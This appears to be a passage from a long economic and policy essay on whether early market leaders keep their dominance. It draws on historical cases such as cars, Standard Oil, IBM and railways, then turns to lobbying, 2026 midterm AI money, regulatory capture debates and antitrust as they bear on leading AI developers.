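Golder and Tellis looked instead for reports written while each market was new. They used 450 articles and 125 books to study 50 kinds of product, from sewing machines to personal computers. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine praised Howard Johnson's, then the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description most people today would guess referred to McDonald's.

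The researchers could analyse the pioneer's record in 36 of the 50 markets. They also identified each market's early leader, the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers in earlier studies | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Failed | few or none counted | 47% | 8% |
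| Still led the market | almost half | 11% | 53% |

Leaving out failed pioneers explains about half of the gap between 30 and 10 percent. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed, so their market share was zero. The 19 survivors averaged 19 percent, nearly twice the average for all 36. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from misidentifying the pioneer. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had come out 14 years before.

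Early leaders did far better than pioneers, although they entered 13 years later on average. Golder and Tellis think heavy spending on building the market explains their success. But the comparison favors early leaders, because a firm becomes one only by beating its rivals, while it becomes a pioneer with its first sale. Late entrants that spent heavily and lost are in neither group. The figures are good evidence that a firm leading a growing market will often lead it later, but they don't show that a company should wait for another to go first.

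Which company counts as the pioneer also depends on how broadly one defines the market. Golder and Tellis call the Dubroni camera of 1864 the pioneer of instant photography, so they treat Polaroid, which came 83 years later, as a latecomer. Someone who thinks Polaroid's camera was a new kind of product would call Polaroid a successful pioneer. Golder and Tellis reply that if markets are defined narrowly enough, every leader is the pioneer of some market.

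Fast technological change seems to hurt pioneers. In durable goods, such as video recorders and dishwashers, 67 percent of pioneers failed, compared with 28 percent in goods such as soap and chocolate. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how latecomers overtake pioneers by finding a better position in the market or by innovating. Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer of safety razors, by repeatedly improving its product.

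Companies sold chatbots long before ChatGPT, so OpenAI is closer to an early leader than a pioneer. If it resembles the early leaders in this study, it has roughly even odds of still leading the consumer market decades from now. Those odds wouldn't apply to revenue, where Anthropic has already overtaken OpenAI.

### Why most car makers disappeared

The economist Steven Klepper found stronger evidence of an early advantage by studying shakeouts, in which the number of firms in an industry falls sharply, usually while its sales keep growing. His 2001 paper, *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, used a list of every company that sold cars commercially in the United States between 1895 and 1966. Because the list includes companies that failed, his results don't have the survivorship problem of the early pioneer studies.

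Eighty-two companies started making cars in 1907. The number of car makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to 9 by 1941. Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of American cars in 1911 and more than 60 percent by the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler together made over 80 percent.

Klepper explains this with a model in which each firm does research to make its cars more cheaply:

firm's cost per car = common cost − saving from its own research + bad luck

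All firms share a common cost. Each firm's saving depends on how much it spends on research and how good it is at research. After one period, every other firm can copy the best improvement for free, so the common cost falls.

Suppose $1 million of research lowers the cost of making a car by $10 for a year, until rivals copy the improvement. A company that makes 200,000 cars a year saves $2 million, twice what the research cost. A company that makes 20,000 saves only $200,000, so it is better off waiting to copy the improvement. The large company therefore always has lower costs, which gives it a higher profit on each car and a reason to expand.

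As companies expand, the price of a car falls. Eventually even a newcomer that is excellent at research would start too small to make a profit, so firms stop entering. Existing firms keep leaving, beginning with the late entrants that are worst at research. If two firms are equally good at research, the one that entered earlier is always larger, because growing takes time and money.

Imitation may not be enough to protect followers. In Klepper's model, most followers disappear even though copying is free and complete. A small lead is enough if the leader can apply each improvement to many more sales before others copy it.

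Klepper tested the model by comparing firms that entered by 1904, between 1905 and 1909, and from 1910 onwards. All three groups left the industry at similar rates for about their first seven years, but after that the earlier entrants left at much lower rates. At age 15, a firm from the earliest group was 76 percent less likely to leave in a given year than one from the latest group, and a firm from the middle group was 48 percent less likely. At age 25, the figures were 90 and 67 percent.

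The model predicts this delay. Later firms had to be better at research to enter, which at first made up for their small size. If a single event, such as a major invention, had caused the shakeout instead, early entrants should have had their advantage when young and lost it as they aged.

Early entrants to the car industry had a much better chance of surviving than later ones, but their chances were still poor. The earliest group had 219 firms, and only 9 firms remained in the whole industry by 1941, so more than 95 percent of the early group had gone by then. The eventual winners, Ford, the main parts of General Motors and the company that became Chrysler, all started between 1901 and 1904, after 69 firms had already entered between 1895 and 1900.

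Experience in other industries also helped. Firms that had made other products before cars, and new firms whose founders had run such businesses, survived longer than firms without relevant experience. Those from the carriage and wagon trade did particularly well, even though the car destroyed the market for carriages.

Employees of successful firms also left to found rivals. Four early firms around Detroit (Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, which became part of General Motors) had 41 descendants, meaning companies founded by people who had worked at one of the four or at another descendant. Of the 12 later Detroit firms that became leading producers, 10 were descendants of the four, including Chevrolet, which General Motors bought and used to take first place from Ford. The founders seem to have benefited from what they had learned at good companies, since firms with inexperienced founders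 did no better in Detroit than elsewhere.

Other industries had similar shakeouts. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) examined cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin, which all lost most of their American producers. In television, firms that had previously made radios were the most successful. *The Making of an Oligopoly* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) found that the number of tyre makers grew for 25 years before it collapsed, and that the pattern of survival fitted the research model.

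*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) instead attributes the wave of tyre factory closures in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916 that made large factories more efficient. If that is right, early entry mattered less in itself than the ability to adopt the machine. Early firms might still have had an advantage if they were already larger, because larger firms could more easily use a machine suited to large-scale production.

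The main mechanism in Klepper's model applies to AI, since a developer with more customers can spread the cost of research over more sales. But the model also assumes that firms keep their existing customers and that rapid growth is expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, partly because customers can switch between AI models easily. If small developers can grow that fast, size protects the leader much less than it protected Ford. The OECD's count of language-model developers was still rising in April 2026, so there is no sign yet of a shakeout.

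### Standard Oil and the merger wave

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in 1870, more than a decade after the American oil industry began. It then had at most about a tenth of the country's refining capacity. In early 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland, and it bought many refineries in other cities during the depression that followed the crash of 1873. Its size also helped it negotiate lower rates from railways. By about 1880 it controlled roughly 90 percent of American refining.

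Standard Oil was still dominant when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, but its market share had fallen to around 64 percent. After drillers found huge oil fields in Texas in 1901, companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew outside its control. Demand was also shifting from lamp oil, Standard's main product, to petrol. The company kept its lead for three decades but could not stop new rivals from taking a large part of a growing market.

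Standard Oil lost its control of the market, but its main owner, Rockefeller, kept his fortune. A court split the company into 34 parts, and each shareholder received a stake in all of them. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the company, became much richer as the shares rose in value. Two of the parts became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999.

Other industries consolidated even faster between 1895 and 1904, when many American firms merged with most of their competitors at once. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), counts more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into these combinations. Of the 93 combinations whose market shares she could trace, 72 controlled at least 40 percent of their industries, and 42 controlled at least 70 percent.

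Many early leaders did not keep their positions. In *The Success of Industrial Mergers* (1935), Shaw Livermore judged that only about half of the important mergers had succeeded. He measured success by earnings, which a company can maintain while losing market share. U.S. Steel, formed in 1901 by the largest merger, made about two thirds of American steel at first, about half by the First World War and about a third in the 1950s, when it was still the country's largest steel company.

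A dominant company may choose to lose market share slowly. It can earn large profits now by keeping prices high, even though this leaves room for smaller rivals to grow, because cutting prices to keep them out would reduce those profits. A falling share is therefore a sign that others can compete, but it doesn't prove that the early leader's owners did badly.

### How IBM overtook the first computer company

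Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computers in the United States but soon lost its lead. It sold a Univac to the Census Bureau in 1951. According to Golder and Tellis, IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955. By the mid-1960s, IBM had roughly two thirds of the market.

IBM entered the computer market late, but it already dominated the market for punched-card equipment, which companies used to process their records. It therefore had money, a sales force and long relationships with the customers most likely to want a computer. Although IBM overtook an early leader in the computer market, it could also be described as an early leader that stayed ahead, because it had wealth and influence before computers arrived.

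The distinction between early leadership in an industry and early wealth matters for AI. If today's leading model developers lose to Google or Microsoft, the gains will go to companies that were already wealthy rather than to the early leaders in AI.

IBM did less well in personal computers. MITS, a small company in New Mexico, sold the first one in 1975. IBM entered in 1981, and Golder and Tellis still list it as the leader around 1990. But IBM had bought its processors from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, and both firms sold the same products to its competitors, so other companies could make computers that ran the same software. In 2005 IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo. Intel and Microsoft stayed dominant for much longer, as chip makers might if AI models become interchangeable.

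### How quickly markets consolidated

These industries consolidated at very different speeds.

| Market | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers | IBM entered the market and came to dominate it | 2 years |
| Oil refining | Standard Oil's share rose from at most a tenth to about 90 percent | about 10 years |
| Cars | Ford and General Motors went from 38 percent of production to over 60 percent | a decade or more |
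| Cars | The number of firms fell from 272 to 9 | 32 years |

The shakeout among carmakers was slow by AI standards. The number of carmakers fell by about 10 percent a year on average, so investors and governments had decades to notice. Consolidation was faster where one company could buy its competitors, or where a large company brought its existing customers into a small, new market.

Shakeouts also tend to come sooner in industries where technology improves quickly. Jovanovic (2006) attributes this to aging equipment. Many firms buy their equipment when the industry is new, so it becomes outdated at about the same time. Each firm must then buy a new generation or leave the industry, and faster progress forces that choice sooner.

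AI developers and cloud companies bought enormous numbers of chips within a few years of ChatGPT's release. If those chips need replacing after about five years, many owners will have to decide in the late 2020s whether to replace them. A shakeout on that schedule would take a few years rather than the three decades it took in the car industry. But AI developers often rent most of their computing, and companies that do so could postpone or avoid the decision.

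### Whether large firms are the same firms

The American economy as a whole has also become more concentrated. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) collected a century of data on the sizes of American businesses and found that the share held by the largest rose persistently. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that.

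Kwon and colleagues calculate that since the 1930s, the share of all corporate assets held by the top 1 percent of companies by assets has risen from 70 to 97 percent. The share held by the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent, while the share held by the rest of the top 1 percent fell from 23 to 9 percent. The very largest companies therefore gained share from fairly large companies as well as from smaller ones.

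Like the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, these figures don't show whether the same companies remain the largest. If ten new companies replaced the ten largest and held a bigger combined share, concentration would rise even though every early leader had dropped out of the top ten. That would support the view that AI will favour large companies without supporting the view that it will favour the ones that are large now.

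Evidence about particular firms is more mixed. *Advertising Age* compared the leading brands in 25 American markets in 1923 with their positions in 1983, and 19 of the 25 were still first. But Golder and Tellis note that the markets were chosen for their stability. Most were for simple goods such as soap, flour and canned fruit. Kodak was one of the 19, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after digital cameras replaced film. Polaroid, which Golder and Tellis list as the leader in instant photography, filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

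National concentration can also rise while competition in each market increases, which may be why other economists find that concentration in narrow product markets fell after 1994. For example, 300 towns might each have one independent shop until three national chains open a branch in every town and the independent shops close. The country then has 3 shop owners instead of 300, but each town has three competing shops instead of one. AI could produce the same pattern if a few companies entered hundreds of industries and competed with one another in all of them.

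### What an AI crash could do

Companies can also gain market share when their rivals run out of money. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) that a railway-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

A bust can have this effect even if the technology works. Investors pay for more capacity than customers are yet willing to buy. When they lose confidence, companies that depend on new investment can't pay their bills. Companies with cash or steady profits from another business can then buy their assets cheaply. OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover its losses, would be far more exposed to a bust than Google.

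American railways went through three such cycles between 1869 and 1896. Annual spending on construction peaked at $400 million in the early 1870s, nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). In 1873, Jay Cooke's bank failed while he was financing a railway to the Pacific. More than a hundred railways went bankrupt and a five-year depression followed (Tiarsmith, 2026, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*).

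The railways did consolidate after these crashes. Another crash in 1893 put about a quarter of the country's track in the hands of court-appointed managers, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the bankrupt lines. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of American track. This supports Wheeler's warning, but many of the people who had led the boom lost their positions, including Cooke, who had been one of the most powerful financiers in the country. The crashes favoured people who still had money and credit afterwards, and they weren't always the early leaders.

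AI spending is large enough to compare reasonably with the railway boom. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. The $700 billion is roughly 2 percent of American GDP, less than half the share that railway spending reached at its peak, but it covers only four companies. Tiarsmith reports a Brookings projection that the AI build-out will become a larger share of the economy than the railway boom was.

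Whether these companies could buy their rivals in a bust depends on how they pay for the build-out. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that their wealth lets them survive short-term losses and profit in the long run. Fortune explains that investors were reassured until recently because big technology companies, unlike the railways, paid for much of the AI boom out of profits. But Morgan Stanley analysts, whom West cites, expect these firms to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half that amount in cash. If they borrow heavily to cover the rest, they may be unable to buy rivals in a bust.

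Chips also lose value much faster than railway track. Suppose a $10 billion data centre consists of $6 billion of chips and $4 billion of land, buildings and power equipment. If the chips lose 30 percent of their value each year and everything else loses 3 percent, the chips are worth about $2.9 billion after two years and $1 billion after five, when the rest is still worth about $3.4 billion. A $10 billion railway that lost 3 percent a year would be worth about $8.6 billion after five years.

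Someone who bought a bankrupt railway got a route that might have no competitor for decades, whereas buying a bankrupt AI company's chips gives an advantage that mostly disappears within a few years, when newcomers can start with better ones. This makes permanent consolidation less likely in AI than in railways. But a data centre's power connection lasts much longer than its chips, and a new one can take years to get. If a few companies bought most of the connected sites during a crash, newcomers could have trouble finding the power to run better chips.

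Past busts also left behind assets that newcomers could use cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that AI is unlikely to spread its benefits as widely as earlier booms did, because the owners of the infrastructure are better able to keep the profits, but it names open-weight models as a possible exception. If a developer goes bankrupt, people who have already downloaded its open-weight models can keep using them, even if competitors buy its data centres.

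## How market position and political power feed each other

Governments help decide whether a rich company may buy its struggling rivals after a crash. That gives the company a reason to spend money on political influence beforehand, and it can then use that influence to protect its wealth.

### How the loop works

The economist Luigi Zingales calls this loop the "Medici vicious circle" in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017). The Medici, bankers who came to rule Florence in the fifteenth century, used money to get political power and political power to make more money. Zingales argues that a large firm can help write the market rules that economists often treat as fixed when they study how firms behave.

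The loop starts with a company that earns more than it needs to stay in business. It can spend some of the surplus on election campaigns and lobbyists. It can also gain access to policymakers less directly, for example by hiring former officials. Politicians who want the company's support, or who have come to agree with it, may give it government contracts, exempt it from a rule, or make it harder for newcomers to enter its market. Any of these can raise the company's profits, which gives it more to spend on political influence.

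How much this loop amplifies an early lead depends on how much extra profit each dollar of political spending brings in and how much of that profit goes back into politics. Suppose each dollar brings in $5 of extra profit, and the company puts 2 percent of that profit into politics. The first dollar brings in $5, of which 10 cents goes back into politics and brings in another 50 cents, and so on. The total is about $5.56, so the loop adds little to the first round. If the company put back 20 percent, each dollar of political spending would fund another, and the loop could sustain itself. Few companies spend anywhere near that much of their profit on politics. But a company that wins a law against newcomers can benefit for years without having to win it again.

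*Political influence and corporate profits* (2026) offers suggestive evidence from Hungary that political favour can concentrate markets. The state gave favoured groups regulatory privileges and often lent them money to buy farmland. Dominant firms in farming, construction and finance gained enough market power to raise their prices, and their profits grew. In Czechia, institutional restraints slowed the same process.

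In Hungary, political power came first and wealth followed. Where a government picks winners like this, a market leader with the wrong political allies can lose to a company that started with little except political connections.

### Why concentration makes lobbying pay

Suppose a new rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry and winning it takes $50 million of lobbying. A firm that would get 40 percent of the gain could pay for all the lobbying and still net $350 million. If fifty firms would each get 2 percent, any firm that paid for the lobbying alone would spend $50 million to gain $20 million, so none will.

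A firm will pay for the lobbying by itself if

its share of the gain × value of the rule > cost of winning it

With these numbers, its share has to be above 5 percent, or above 20 percent if $50 million buys only a one-in-four chance of success. The large firm would still pay in that case, since its expected gain is $100 million.

The fifty small firms could each contribute $1 million and make $19 million. But each would do even better by letting the other forty-nine pay, so they may all wait for somebody else to contribute.

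*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2025) gives another reason why competitive industries may lobby less. Suppose the rule saves the industry $1 billion, but competition forces the firms to pass 90 percent of that on to customers, leaving the industry with $100 million. Even the firm with a 40 percent share gains only $40 million, which is less than the cost of lobbying. If the firms merge and stop competing on price, they can keep much more of the saving.

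AI developers' prices have been falling fast, so a rule that lowered every developer's costs might mostly help their customers. A developer would benefit more from a rule that hurt its rivals, because that would weaken the competition that passes gains on to customers.

The example leaves out trade associations, which collect fees from many firms and lobby for all of them. Thousands of American car dealers have preserved state laws that stop manufacturers from selling directly to the public, although no dealer has a large share of the market.

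It also leaves out opponents. A rule worth $1 billion to one industry usually costs somebody else money, and they can lobby too. Sometimes the opponent is another firm in the same industry, which is why Cowgill and colleagues include two kinds of political favour in their model. Two firms sell similar products, and the price that firm i can charge is

price = A + aR + bFᵢ − Q

Here A is the size of the market and Q is the two firms' total output. R is government help for both firms, such as a barrier against newcomers. Fᵢ is a favour for firm i alone, such as preference in government contracts. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each kind of help affects demand. For simplicity, production costs are zero.

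If A is 90 and the government helps nobody, each firm sells 30 units at a price of 30 and makes a profit of 900. If the government helps both firms by adding 9 to the price formula, each firm's profit rises to 1,089. If it gives help of the same size to the first firm alone, that firm's profit rises to 1,296 and its rival's falls to 729. The rival would therefore pay up to 171 to stop it.

A merger has opposite effects on these two kinds of lobbying. The firms may spend less because they stop competing with each other for private favours, but they may spend more on lobbying that benefits both because they no longer have to worry about which of them pays for it. Theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

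### Political spending after mergers

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti matched records of mergers between 1999 and 2017 with the lobbying and campaign spending of companies registered with the American securities regulator. Firms that merge differ in many ways from firms that don't, so the researchers couldn't simply compare the two groups. Their first method followed the same firms before and after a merger and assumed that, once they had adjusted for other factors, the exact timing of the merger was unrelated to how much firms gained from political spending. Their second method used the fact that mergers come in waves across the economy, and compared firms that were more and less exposed to those waves because of their pre-existing characteristics.

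Lobbying rose after mergers under both methods. In the 2023 version, Cowgill and colleagues put the increase at $74,000 to $106,000 per half-year, about 22 percent of what merging firms spent on average. Their 2025 summary gives a range of 15 to 35 percent, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical merging firm. The increase was larger when the firms were large or in the same industry. Trade associations also lobbied more, and some firms set up their first in-house lobbying team. Campaign contributions rose too, but that result was weaker and didn't hold in every analysis.

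A firm might lobby more around a merger just to get the deal approved. If so, spending should start to rise before the merger, but the researchers found no sign of that. A change in an industry could still cause both mergers and lobbying, for example if new regulation gave firms a reason both to combine and to lobby.

The study measures what firms spend on lobbying, so it can't show whether they got what they wanted, and the sums are tiny for a large company. Its findings are good evidence that consolidation strengthens the motive to lobby, but they don't show much about how far lobbying protects a firm's position. The leading AI developers have also grown mainly by winning customers, and a company that grows that way may still have strong rivals competing with it for private favours.

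### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections for Congress were the first general elections in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

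Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

Stan puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage's total is slightly lower, at $72.3 million. Groups that favour light regulation, the side most people would call "the industry", spent $27.9 million of that. Groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, some of which came from people who work in the industry.

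The two networks spent on opposite sides in a few races. Fortune reports that in a Democratic primary in Illinois, one of Leading the Future's committees spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and one of Public First's spent about $1 million attacking him; another candidate won.

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained little even if its money decided the result. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the campaign raised Bores's profile.

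Both networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage lists two other competitive races that the network entered and lost, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive.

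Public First supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans lost. Two groups that want to make AI money a political liability did even better, as all the candidates they targeted lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so party seems to have mattered far more than AI money from any side.

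The win rates that campaign groups report are a poor guide to their influence, because any group can achieve a high rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry and a model for the AI groups, claimed that about 92 percent of its candidates won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

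The record matters because a super PAC can influence politicians without changing any election. A senator who expects $40 million of hostile ads from an industry may vote the way it wants, and then the industry doesn't have to spend anything. Fairshake took credit when the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million against his return, and he won. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups too.

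AI companies were also trying to persuade voters who disliked what they were building. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That probably overstates the effect, since many people can care about an issue without it deciding their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in a pre-election poll that let people name any issue, less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres as the most important.

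OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But AI companies have spent only a little of what they could. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $79 million of revenue about every ten hours. The midterms are good evidence that a modest amount of money can't overcome an unfavourable election. They are weaker evidence about what ten times as much could do, though the $64 million that failed in a single Ohio race suggests that even very large sums have limits.

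### What companies won outside elections

Lobbying usually costs companies less than campaigning. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Meta was behind both in AI but had been rich for much longer and had far more interests to protect. Early wealth therefore seems to buy more lobbying than an early lead in AI does.

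The fight over state AI laws shows how much the outcome depends on who decides. Several large technology companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December, President Trump gave the ban's supporters part of what they wanted by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had argued for the order.

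The executive order is evidence of company power, but it can't repeal a state law, and the next president can cancel it. Trump may also have wanted the order for his own reasons.

Companies also influenced the text of New York's RAISE Act. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied for changes, and the governor signed the bill only after legislative leaders agreed to lower the limit to $1 million.

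### Whether safety rules protect the leading laboratories

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result, because established firms want rules that keep competitors out.

Sacks believes this is happening in AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. A year later he called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Even a rule proposed in good faith can burden a small company more than a large one, because the large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests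 over far more sales.

Amodei replied in 2025 that California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same $500 million threshold. Developers above it must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both laws apply only to developers that have trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power, so they don't cover a start-up that builds an application on somebody else's model. Even a start-up that trains a frontier model is exempt from the main duties until it has large sales.

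Among developers above the threshold, the burden still falls more heavily on smaller ones. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year, probably an overestimate for publishing plans and reporting incidents. A developer with $500 million of annual revenue would pay 2 percent of it. Anthropic, whose revenue at its third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, would pay about 0.015 percent. The smaller developer, though no longer a small start-up, might be the sort of rival that could threaten a leader.

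Other costs matter far more, however. Anthropic spends $10 million on computing in a little over two hours. A company that can't afford to comply with the RAISE Act can't afford to compete at the frontier, so the law does little to protect the leaders. Judging by the thresholds, Amodei has the better argument about current laws.

Sacks's objection is stronger against stricter rules. A law that made developers responsible for everything people did with their models would be much harder on open-weight developers, who can't monitor their users or recall a model after releasing it. That could remove the lowest-priced competition the leading companies face, whatever its effect on safety.

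In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. The wait would not necessarily favour the leader. If every developer must wait 90 days after reaching the same level, a follower three months behind will still be three months behind. If the rule covers only the largest developers, exempt rivals can catch up during the wait.

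The power to block training would be easier to capture, because officials would have to judge each case and would probably depend on the leading developers for much of their technical knowledge. A well-connected developer might get approval sooner. How independent those officials are, and who pays them, could matter more than any revenue threshold.

Opposing regulation can also serve private interests. Leading the Future's donors argue that regulation entrenches incumbents, but they have invested in AI companies that would save money if states couldn't regulate them. Both sides stand to gain from the policy they recommend, so their motives don't show which policy is better.

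### When the state constrains the leaders

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows political power working against a leading company. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and officials argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. When Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, officials could have simply ended the contract. Instead, they designated the company a supply chain risk, which also affected what military contractors could use. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views. During the dispute, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

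The courts have so far struck down one designation of Anthropic and upheld the other. Companies can therefore challenge the state in court, but the process is slow.

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, despite the business it says it lost. The state could hurt the company badly and help a rival, but Anthropic still overtook that rival.

Zingales argues that a market economy needs a balance between firms and the state, because firms that are too strong write the rules for their own benefit, while a state that is too strong can take what firms have built, openly or by demanding a large part of their returns. A government that can punish a company for its contract terms also gives every other company a reason to invest in political connections. State power can therefore strengthen the loop between market position and political power as well as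 break it.

Other constraints come from consumer protection. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same month over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. These actions show that governments can force the leading companies to answer questions about their conduct and perhaps to change their products. But the actions aren't aimed at market share, and a large company can absorb the legal costs more easily than a small one.

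Governments designed antitrust law to break up market power, and the Supreme Court used it to break up Standard Oil in 1911. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, argue that modern authorities use it too narrowly. They count more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, and say that authorities have overlooked the harm from deals between companies that don't compete directly. Supporting a company is much less than controlling it, so the number alone isn't a good measure of Google's power. The criticism matters for AI because the large cloud companies have bought stakes in AI developers that are their customers.

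Authorities have started to act on AI more directly. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI providers out of WhatsApp. The dispute is about distribution, where early wealth may help most, since Meta can offer its assistant to billions of people who already use its apps.

The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The case shows that the state can constrain one of the world's richest companies, but Google kept the business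 intact.

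## Whether one AI company could come to dominate the whole economy

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker repeated a rumour on the *All-In* podcast that Dario Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point", according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. Baker said he had heard it from people he trusted, whom he didn't name, and that he probably wouldn't bet on Anthropic becoming the only one.

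Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the story "completely false", and the company's head of communications also denied it. Douglas argued that governments shouldn't let any company have that much influence and that no market in the world was more competitive than AI. Baker thanked him for setting the record straight, but said that many serious people believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public warnings. The fullest record of the exchange is *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), which is in Chinese.

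Amodei then wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", mainly because of the scaling laws. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that Amodei considered this very different from saying that only one or a few companies would exist. Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, pointed out that Amodei hadn't directly addressed the alleged remark.

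The remark is therefore second-hand, and Anthropic denies it, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei expects. But the possibility is worth examining whoever raised it. Douglas complained that the same critics say both that Anthropic has no protection from competitors and that it could become the only company left. Both claims could be true at different times, if rivals can copy a company's AI now but couldn't keep up once AI does most of the research.

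### Why companies stop growing

Even very profitable companies stop growing long before they take over the economy. The economist Ronald Coase offered an explanation in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Buying something from another company has costs besides the price, such as finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and enforcing it. A company can avoid those costs by doing the work itself, but then it has more work to manage. It grows until doing one more task itself would cost as much as paying another company to do it.

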